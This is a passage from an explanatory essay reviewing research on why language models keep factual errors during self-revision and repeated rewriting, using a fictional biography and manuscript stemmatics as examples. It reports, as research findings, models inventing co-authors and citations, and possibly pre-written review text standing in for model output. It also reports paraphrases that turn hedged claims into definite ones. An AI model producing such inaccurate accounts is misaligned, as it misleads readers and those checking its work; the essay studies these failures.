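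PaLM 2 could solve these puzzles once it was given the location of its mistake, but a model can't work out every fact that way. Being told that "Graz" is wrong helps only if the model's weights contain the right answer, "Linz". But for the invented book, the location is nearly all the model needs, because the right correction is to delete the sentence. GPT-4's translation about the diabetic mice also improved once feedback had located its errors.

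A model can have the information it needs to find an error and still miss it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate mistakes in mathematics solutions even when they could consult a correct solution.

A critic can also settle on the wrong kind of error. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B answered 100 difficult questions that required combining facts from several passages. After each failed attempt, the model had to assign its first mistake to one of five categories. It chose formatting in 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, and for 58 questions it chose formatting on every attempt. Some of these diagnoses may have been right, because the scoring could reject an answer over its format.

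Accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when the model could reflect in its own words, although this difference could be due to chance. Zhou had also chosen 55 of the questions because free-text reflection had eventually solved them, which gave that method an advantage.

### Signs of doubt that never reach the text

A model's writing can leave out information that its computation contains about a claim. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) measured the perplexity of a model of classical Chinese on real and invented historical events. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. It was 2.39 times as high for the invented events as for the real ones, but the model's writing expressed no matching uncertainty. The model used more expressions of doubt when it had learned the answer, because such phrases are a stylistic convention in classical Chinese.

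Asking a model how confident it is may not reveal whether its claim is false either. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later either committed to the answer or abstained. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted whether it was right better than stated confidence did.

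Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where such information gets lost. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half were invalid, but the model answered YES every time. A probe of its internal activity could still separate valid from invalid conclusions, with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance.

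Most of that information was already in the model's output. Before answering, the model assigns scores to YES and NO, and the difference between them separated valid conclusions from invalid ones at 0.89. The difference was larger for valid conclusions, but it favoured YES even for invalid ones. Moving the cut-off for a YES answer raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe improved on the output scores by only about 0.01.

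When models wrote conclusions in their own words, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe may therefore detect that an answer looks incomplete rather than that it is false, which is a reason to doubt some earlier reports of hidden knowledge. All of these results come from logic and maze problems and from models with at most 8 billion weights.

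For questions of fact, the evidence of a hidden signal is weaker. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), predictions of whether an answer was right improved by about 3 percentage points at most when they used the model's internal activity rather than features of the prompt. That gain is within the experiment's margin of error. The paper contrasts this with the choice between refusing and making something up, which must leave some trace inside the model because the model's own computation produces it. Whether an answer is true also depends on the world, and the model may hold no record of the relevant facts.

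Even a strong internal signal may not help a model correct its errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. When a detection triggered an instruction to recheck, the models made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

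### Errors that a model repeats every time

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time it was asked for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. Other errors stay the same from one sample to the next. *DECK* (2026) classifies false answers by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens a high probability. Checks that look for disagreement or low probability miss a false answer that is both repeated and probable. A second model may miss it too, if both learned the same misconception from similar training texts.

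The share of errors that persist across prompts depends heavily on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared models' answers to different prompts and found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, appeared whatever the prompt. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, were random much more often, which suggests guessing. On TruthfulQA, the results of four common methods of detecting false answers were clearly related to whether an answer was consistent, but not to whether it was correct.

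*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) explains some of this by distinguishing missing knowledge from wrong knowledge. If the model lacks a fact, no answer stands out and its answers tend to vary. If it has learned something false, it can give the same false answer confidently every time, and the most direct way to detect the error is to check the answer against external evidence. The paper assigned these labels retrospectively, so a user can't rely on them to tell which kind of error a particular sentence contains.

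Repetition also doesn't prove that the model learned the error from its training texts. *DECK* notes that models can produce confident, repeatable fabrications when asked questions that no model could answer. Similarly, GPT-4 had no knowledge of the textbook it invented but kept guessing the same two authors.

### How much is ignorance, and how much is poor recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models lack a fact and how often they have stored it but fail to recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact.

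The model counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer four questions without that text, each correctly in more than half of its attempts. Two of the questions reversed the order in which the article gave the fact. For example, a model might answer correctly when asked where the band Oasis played their first gig, but not when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and still failed to recall 11% to 12% when they reasoned. More than 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 couldn't produce were ones it had stored but failed to recall.

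Rare facts were mostly stored but hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. In the models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

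The gap between storage and recall might look smaller under different definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once with the original text, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The surrounding text may also help a model infer an answer it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

These results are compatible with the theory of facts seen only once, because the theory concerns different facts. Developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, so few of its facts are likely to be as rare as a birthday that appears only in one obituary. Errors about well-documented people and events are now largely failures to use stored knowledge, at least in the strongest models. Errors about facts that appear once or twice in the training texts more often occur because the model hasn't stored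 the fact, and the same is true of most fabrications.

The models could also recognise some answers that they couldn't produce. Questions in the opposite direction were harder than ordinary ones when the model had to supply the answer, but generally no harder when it could choose from a list. A critic reading the Marwede biography has no such list, because the draft gives only the wrong city. The critic might do better if it first listed several possible birthplaces.

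Ignorance may explain why the revision kept the invented book, but it can't explain why it kept Graz.

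## Does the model overlook errors because the draft is its own?

A model that can recall that a person was born in Linz might still leave "born in Graz" in its draft because it wrote the sentence itself. On this explanation, the model accepts a sentence in its own draft that it would check if someone else had written it. If so, developers could get the model to correct many more errors just by presenting the draft as another writer's work.

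Chat systems make the idea easy to test. The model receives the whole conversation as one long text, with hidden markers showing which parts came from the user, the model or a tool. Researchers can therefore insert a sentence they wrote into the part marked as the model's reply and see how the model continues.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares conversations that differ only in where the error appears. In one example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already contained "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn there. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model replied that the answer was 2 and explained how addition works.

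The test has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had added to the solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. An error counts as corrected if the model reaches the right answer. Tsui then calculates

> blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

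If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 75%. A model that corrects the same share in both places has a blind spot of zero. Across 14 models with publicly available weights and no special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

| Problems | Corrected in the model's own turn | Corrected in its own turn after the word "Wait" | Corrected in the user's message |
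|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

These averages work out to a blind spot of about 45% on the trivial questions, 79% on school mathematics and 68% on the harder problems. The models could correct the same errors in the user's message, so ignorance can't explain the gap. The models differed a lot. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

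The test doesn't quite show that models overlook errors because they wrote them, since the model hadn't written the error in either version. The model's task also differs between the two versions, because it has to reply to a user's message but isn't asked to check a sentence in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the label from that of the position in the conversation, and claims only that the "conversational role" of the text matters.

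### Why the word "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

However, "Wait" hints that something is wrong, like the question "Are you sure?", which made models abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Every problem in Tsui's test contains an error, so the results can't show how many right answers models would abandon after "Wait".

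Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Developers usually train chat models on polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. In five common collections of such answers, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

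To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and the model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model improved at mathematics too, even though more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so it seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking.

Most of that reduction was a real improvement. After training, the model corrected 36.3% of the school mathematics errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. The rest of the reduction came from the model correcting fewer of the same errors when they were in the user's message (55.6%, down from 65.2%), which also makes the blind spot smaller because the measure is a ratio.

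Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each error. Subtracting the average for errors in the user's message from the average for errors in the model's own turn gives a direction that reflects whose turn the text is in.

Pushing Llama's activity in this direction, towards the pattern for a user's message, raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect. The word "Wait" barely shifted either model's activity in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

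### Reasoning models and preference for their own work

Reasoning models mostly have a small blind spot or none, and some corrected slightly more errors in their own turn than in the user's message. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning. Averaged over the three sets of problems, it corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" without reasoning raised the 4.5% to 79.3%. The blind spot that Tsui measured therefore probably matters less for current models that reason first.

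But reasoning may not remove every form of favouritism. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same work more favourably when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in a new conversation, especially if they really produced it. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect.

### Errors that the models had really made

In a self-revision loop, the errors are the model's own. Tsui also tested this case, using wrong answers that three small models had given in two existing collections. The models had corrected none of these errors, so the correction rate in their own turn was zero by definition. Tsui then put each error into a user's message to the model that had made it.

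| Model | Kind of error | Number of errors | Corrected in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, first collection | 138 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, second collection | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, second collection | 172 | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics, second collection | 198 | 6.1% |

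The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors. For factual errors, they corrected 4 of 76 and 14 of 130, or about 9% overall. The samples are small, so the true rate for Qwen2.5-7B could be from almost zero to about 10%.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct. But the figures may be too high as a measure of the effect of changing the label, since some answers could have come out right just because the model got another attempt. Tsui didn't compare the results with a second attempt that left the error in the model's own turn.

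Results for planted and real errors differ so much because the errors arise differently. A planted error is usually one the model wouldn't have made, so it can probably produce the right answer. The model's own errors occur mostly where its knowledge, recall or reasoning has already failed. Moving an error into the user's message can raise the correction rate only as far as the model's ability to correct that error allows. For the planted errors in school mathematics, the rate rose from 18% to 88%, but for real errors it rose from zero to between 4% and 11%.

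The blind-spot formula does not show this difference. It would give the real errors a score of 100%, the worst possible, even though changing the label corrected very few of them.

Suppose a researcher changed Marwede's birthplace from "Linz" to "Graz" in a correct biography. A model that knew her birthplace would probably correct the error if a user sent it the text. A model that wrote "Graz" itself has already failed to recall "Linz" once and might fail again. Whether the text is labeled as the model's own or a user's makes even less difference for the invented book, which the model can't check from memory in either case.

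These low rates come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and stronger models may do much better. GPT-4 rejected about three quarters of its own false claims about senators when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in a separate conversation. Those errors were probably easier to recognise, since GPT-4 had given its answer before doing any reasoning, and each check covered a single claim.

### Flagging a wrong claim without changing the answer

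A model can also get the right answer without mentioning that an earlier claim was wrong. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked separately at whether a model got the right answer and whether it flagged the error. They inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's written reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they first gave the model an identical copy of the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a claim as flagged only if the model explicitly identified it as wrong.

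The experiment covered nine models and three kinds of problem, in 12 combinations with 30 problems each. In 10 of the 12, at least one of the new labels clearly raised the share of flagged claims, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the 30 claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but 28 when they also came from the user. On arithmetic, the share Claude Sonnet 4 flagged rose from 53% to 93%. Chen and colleagues used only problems on which the model had left the claim uncorrected when nobody asked for an audit, so the gains apply to cases where models need help.

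Repeating the claim alone had little effect. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 16.7% of the arithmetic errors without a second copy of the claim, 23.3% with a second copy in its own reasoning, and 70.0% with that copy in a memory entry. But the sender's role can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues kept the memory entry's role and position but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word, the model flagged only 30.0%, slightly less than with plain brackets around the claim.

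The final answers hardly improved:

| Model | Where the wrong claim appeared | Claim flagged | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Also in a memory entry | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Own reasoning only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Also in a memory entry | 86.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Also as calculator output | 3.3% | 86.7% |

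With 30 problems per row, all the changes in the final answers could be due to chance. The models had often worked out the right answer internally without flagging the earlier claim as wrong. In arithmetic, this does little harm to the final answer. But a biography has no final answer apart from its sentences, so if a model registers "born in Graz" as doubtful but doesn't flag it, the error stays in the text. Flagging could therefore matter more for prose than for arithmetic.

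The gains might not carry over to facts, since all the problems involved arithmetic or logic. Chen and colleagues also knew which claim was wrong and copied only that one. In an ordinary draft nobody has marked the error, so an editor would have to relabel every claim. The experiment doesn't measure how many correct claims the model would then reject.

Instructions also affect whether a model accepts an error. In a related experiment, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its memory in 3.3% of cases. When Chen and colleagues told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate rose to 70%. An editing prompt that tells a model to keep the facts unchanged may similarly discourage checking, even if the draft comes from the user.

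### Review in a new session

Pasting a draft into a new session takes it out of the model's own turn. Many self-revision loops already do something similar by sending the draft back as plain text in a new request. When factual errors survive in those loops, it can't be because the draft is in the model's own turn. The blind spot is more likely to affect people who ask the model to revise its draft in the same conversation.

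*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewing in a new session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean (computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. One was a second review in the original session, to check whether any benefit came from looking twice. Another was a review in a new session that included the original request, to check whether it helps to know what the user wanted.

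| What the reviewer could see | Reported problems that were planted errors | Planted errors found | F1 | Planted factual errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session: draft only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 48% |
| New session: draft and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 41% |
| Original session: first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 50% |
| Original session: second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 40% |

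F1 combines the first two columns into a score that is high only when both are. By that measure, a new session with only the draft was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. For factual errors, the new session and the single review scored almost the same, at 48% and 50%. If the model's own conversation were the main reason it missed factual errors, it should have found many more of them in the new session.

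An earlier version of the study reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the problem descriptions in one run of the single review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output, so Song excluded that run. Without it, two of the three advantages were no longer statistically clear.

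Language may also have affected the comparison. The model wrote its reviews in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the original ones. The scoring program compared all the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors. The mismatch could have lowered the new sessions' scores, but the model may also review better in English, which would have raised them.

Song's own paper provides a small example with real errors. Claude helped to write it, and a review in a new session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. A later session that focused on the references found wrong author names in 7 of the 15 entries, and 3 of those 7 had invented co-authors. The earlier reviewer had seen the draft without its history but hadn't flagged those names.

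Song later checked every citation against its source and removed a claim that the blind spot Tsui measured rises with task difficulty, from 45.2% to 79.2%, because these figures don't appear in Tsui's paper. They can be calculated from its average correction rates for trivial questions and school mathematics. The claim was still wrong, because in Tsui's data the blind spot falls to about 68% on the harder problems.

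## What happens to facts over many rounds of rewriting?

When a model revises its own text over several rounds, it works from the latest version, like a scribe copying a copy. It can't look back at the first draft unless the loop keeps earlier drafts in its input. Researchers have run such chains for up to 100 rounds, usually by having models translate, paraphrase, relay or edit a text rather than improve it. They mostly measure how well the last version agrees with the first, so a chain that faithfully preserved a false birthplace would get a perfect score.

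### Four possible fates of a claim

Suppose the draft biography had stated Marwede's birthplace more cautiously: "She was probably born in Graz, according to one obituary." Four things can happen to this claim when a model rewrites the text.

| Fate | Text after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Kept | One obituary suggests that she was born in Graz. |
| Dropped | She was a botanist who specialised in mosses. |
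| Altered | She probably died in Graz, according to one obituary. |
| Restated with more confidence | She was born in Graz. |

The last version has also lost its source.

Dropping a false claim makes the text more accurate, while dropping a true one makes it less complete. Random changes almost always make a true claim false but rarely make a false claim true, because a fact such as a person's birthplace has one right answer and thousands of possible wrong ones.

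### A news story translated a hundred times

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. They used 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and news. After each round trip they scored the English version against the original text with the FActScore method, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

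The damage depended heavily on the language. With Llama and the news stories, the score fell four or five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mistral lost more than Llama in every language. The worst chain mixed the two models and passed each text through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. After ten rounds, which is 50 translations, the original text supported only 5.4% of the claims. After 100 rounds, the figure was 4%, mainly because so few supported claims had been left to lose.

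In one story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a rock fell off it. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion. By the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car. The number appeared in every round, but its meaning changed from a car's value to a fine and then to compensation. A program that only searched for "50,000" would have counted the fact as preserved.

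Translating a text through Thai damages it more than editing it in English, so Mohamed and colleagues also asked models to rephrase 30 news stories repeatedly while preserving their full meaning. The wording changed quickly. Facts disappeared more steadily, and the loss hadn't levelled off after 100 rounds.

A lower temperature and a stricter prompt each preserved more facts. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. With the temperature close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept losing them. The scores probably understate the total loss, because FActScore, the measure used, doesn't penalise omissions.

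### Documents edited twenty times

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 larger and mostly newer models on 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles and accounts. They chose edits that a model can undo. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original ledger. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, a program written for that kind of document compared the result with the original. The table gives the similarity in percent.

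| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

The loss averaged about 50% across all 19 models. The program weights parts of a document differently, so this figure isn't a count of lost facts. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. Models released since then probably do better, given that GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are only 16 months apart.

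GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000 tokens. Giving it tools for editing files and running code lowered its main score slightly, to 68.3%.

Weaker models mostly dropped material, while stronger ones mostly altered it. Missing items accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Laban and colleagues calculated these shares by counting items before and after, so an item that a model dropped and replaced with an invented one counts as altered. Stronger models' errors are harder to spot because someone who knows the ledger may notice that it has become shorter, but a wrong amount in a complete ledger doesn't stand out.

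### Do hedges and sources disappear first?

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass an invented 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 steps, and repeated the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city always survived. Hedges and the opinions of named people had a half-life of one step, and quotations and percentages lasted only slightly longer.

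The prompt asked each model to pass on "the important parts", which encourages cutting qualifications, and the article contained only two of the hedges the study tracked. A missing hedge also doesn't prove that a claim became more certain, because the whole claim may have been cut. Even so, the resulting text seemed more trustworthy than it should have. Across the study's experiments, people rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

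*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how paraphrasing changes the certainty of a statement. Five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. In one case, a lung disease that the radiologist had offered as a possible explanation became the definite cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain in one round, and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. The share that became less certain hardly grew. For the sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came in the first round.

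Repeated rewriting can also weaken claims. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4, so the cautious versions had become more assertive and the forceful ones less so. A carefully hedged draft is therefore at particular risk of overstatement. However, Belem and colleagues found that two models also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that were already stated confidently.

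Facts also change when the notes an AI system keeps about past conversations are repeatedly rewritten. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found growing changes in the dates of events and in whether the notes described an event as planned, uncertain or past.

Instructions help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so they roughly cancelled out in the average. Instructions can also make errors more likely. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that asking some models to be faithful to the original doubled the likelihood of overgeneralised conclusions in single-pass summaries of research.

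Low temperature, which preserved facts in the translation chains, made the distortion of certainty worse, probably because the most likely wording of a finding is often one without hedging.

### Do false claims fare differently from true ones?

Nobody appears to have followed both true and false claims through the same chain of rewrites with no outside input. Mohamed and colleagues assumed that their original texts were true, and Laban and colleagues compared each document with its first version, whether or not that version was correct. Liu tracked false claims, but new copies of them kept arriving from outside.

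The closest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who had models rate how far they supported or opposed scientific claims, then compared the ratings with how much each claim's certainty changed in paraphrase. They found no meaningful correlation. A low rating apparently does little to stop a model from strengthening a claim when paraphrasing it. But the claims came from scientific papers, so probably few were plainly false.

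*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises mathematical models of iterated learning, in which each learner sees only the output of the one before. In these models, the chain drifts towards what the learners already expect and away from the evidence. If language models behave this way, repeated rewriting could correct some false claims about well-known facts. "Graz" might become "Linz", because the model already associates Marwede with Linz. The same drift would damage true claims that are unusual, much as scribes' trivialisations did. It would probably leave the invented moss flora in place, since one would expect a moss specialist to have written a book on mosses.

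### Why losses don't add up evenly

If each round preserves any given fact with a probability of 0.98, the expected share of facts that survive n rounds is

> 0.98ⁿ

If this barely noticeable loss continued at the same rate each round, about 82% would remain after ten rounds, 67% after 20 and 13% after 100.

Real chains don't follow this curve, partly because some facts are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half the facts always survive and the other half survive each round with a probability of 0.96. The first round still preserves 98% on average, but 51% of the facts remain after 100 rounds instead of 13%. The library article followed a similar pattern, losing about two thirds of its details in the first 20 steps. At that rate, less than 1% would have remained after 100 steps, but 34% did. The fragile details disappeared early, leaving mostly durable ones such as the name of the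 city.

Losses also come in clusters. If a text contains 100 facts and each has an independent 2% chance of being lost in each round, the text will usually have between 74 and 90 left after ten rounds. If each round instead has a 2% chance of destroying the whole text, the average is still about 82 facts, but about 18% of texts have lost everything and the rest are intact.

The documents that Laban and colleagues tested were closer to the second case. Pairs of edits that each lost at least ten points accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one such error in 38% of its runs. A few rounds without a large loss are therefore weak evidence that the next round will avoid one.

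A fact can be lost, along with everything near it, because of its position in the text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a model that kept rewriting a summary of its sessions with a user. After session 8, the line naming the user's favourite skincare brand was 40% of the way through the summary. By session 30, the summary had grown from 340 to 1,255 words, and the line was 93% of the way through. The next few versions exceeded the word limit, so the system cut text from the end, which removed the brand.

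### Why a text can settle while it is still wrong

When a model revises a text repeatedly with a fixed instruction and no randomness, each new version depends only on the one before. Once the model returns a text unchanged, it will do so in every later round. A false sentence can persist this way as easily as a true one, because the result depends on how the model tends to word the text, and no step checks the text against the world. GPT-5.5's revisions of conference abstracts soon stopped changing, and any factual errors could have remained in them.

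Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured where texts settle. They ran six models for 50 rounds on 20 starting texts, with instructions to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text. They didn't measure facts, but scored toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a straight line:

> final value = a + b × starting value

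If b is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly moves any starting value toward a limit of a ÷ (1 − b). With a = 6 and b = 0.5, for example, a text's difficulty goes from 20 to 16, 14 and 13, approaching 12. The changes shrink because each rewrite halves the remaining distance to 12.

Every combination of model, task and property had such a limit. The pull towards it was weakest when the models had to rephrase without changing the meaning, and strongest when they were free to continue the text. In tests on Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the pull for rephrasing but not for continuation. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing tends to fall into a cycle of wordings rather than settle on a single version.

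A text can also remain stable after it has been damaged. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat the same pair of edits ten times, its score fell from 94.0% after the first pair to 87.1% after the last. When the edits to the same documents varied, it fell to 66.9%. Repeating the same edit seems to do most of its damage early, while each new kind of edit can damage something else. In a longer test with varied edits, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100. The decline slowed but did not level off.

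*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested self-critique in three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) over 144 ten-round sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. It measured the edit distance between successive versions, adjusted for length. Without outside help, the average change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models were settling on wrong answers as well as right ones.

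Other sequences included one outside check in the third round, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact. The change per round then rose by 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four. DeVilling concludes that even a little outside evidence restarts a stalled loop. But almost any new material would make a text change more, and edit distance counts rewordings as well as corrections, so the rise doesn't show that more answers were correct.

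The instructions may also have contributed to the stalling, since they barred the models from adding new information except at the outside check. Many sequences never quite stalled, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences without a check reached the study's threshold for a plateau, an average change below 0.05 over three rounds.

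## Can comparing several drafts recover the truth?

After a chain of rewrites, the reader has one text and no easy way to tell what has changed. Editors of ancient books often have several copies made by different scribes, and the copies don't all have errors in the same places. Someone who doubts a biography written by a model could similarly ask for it five times, or ask five models, and keep what the drafts agree on. Whether that works depends on how the drafts are related.

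### How editors rebuild a lost text

An editor reconstructing a lost text starts by collecting the surviving copies, called witnesses, and noting where they differ. Suppose a medieval chronicle survives in five copies, A to E. A, B and C place a siege at Graz, while D and E place it at Linz. Both versions make sense, and a majority vote would choose Graz.

The editor then looks for common errors, mistakes that several copies share and that two scribes are unlikely to make independently. In A, B and C, an account of a harvest interrupts the story of the siege in mid-sentence, presumably because a leaf fell out of an earlier manuscript and someone put it back in the wrong place. All three copies must therefore descend from one lost manuscript, X, which had the misplaced leaf. Only shared errors can show this, because copies that agree on a correct reading may each have kept it from the original.

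C repeats all of B's other mistakes and leaves out exactly one line of B, from its first word to its last. Its scribe evidently copied B and skipped a line. The editor discards C, because it contains no evidence about the chronicle that B doesn't already provide. Apart from mistakes found in all five copies, D and E share no errors with each other or with the rest, so the family tree looks like this:

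- the archetype (lost), the latest common ancestor of all surviving copies
  - X (lost)
    - A
    - B
      - C
  - D
  - E

A and B both have Graz, so X had Graz too. That leaves three independent branches, and two of them have Linz. If Graz had been in the archetype, two scribes would have had to change it to Linz separately. The editor therefore prints Linz, although most of the copies have Graz.

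If D and E had shared an error that the other copies lacked, there would be only two branches, one for each city. The editor would then have to choose by other means, such as asking which reading a scribe would more easily have changed into the other.

In all five copies, the siege also lasts a hundred years. Comparing them can't correct this mistake, because the archetype already had it. The editor can only conjecture what the author wrote, perhaps "a hundred days".

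### Which drafts count as separate

A revised draft is like copy C, because the model made it from a text that still exists. Four rounds of revision might produce five biographies that say Marwede was born in Graz, but four of them derive from the first. Their agreement is still slight evidence, because the model could have corrected the city. Suppose a reviser changes 10% of false birthplaces and 1% of true ones. A birthplace with a 50% chance of being right would have a 52% chance after surviving one revision.

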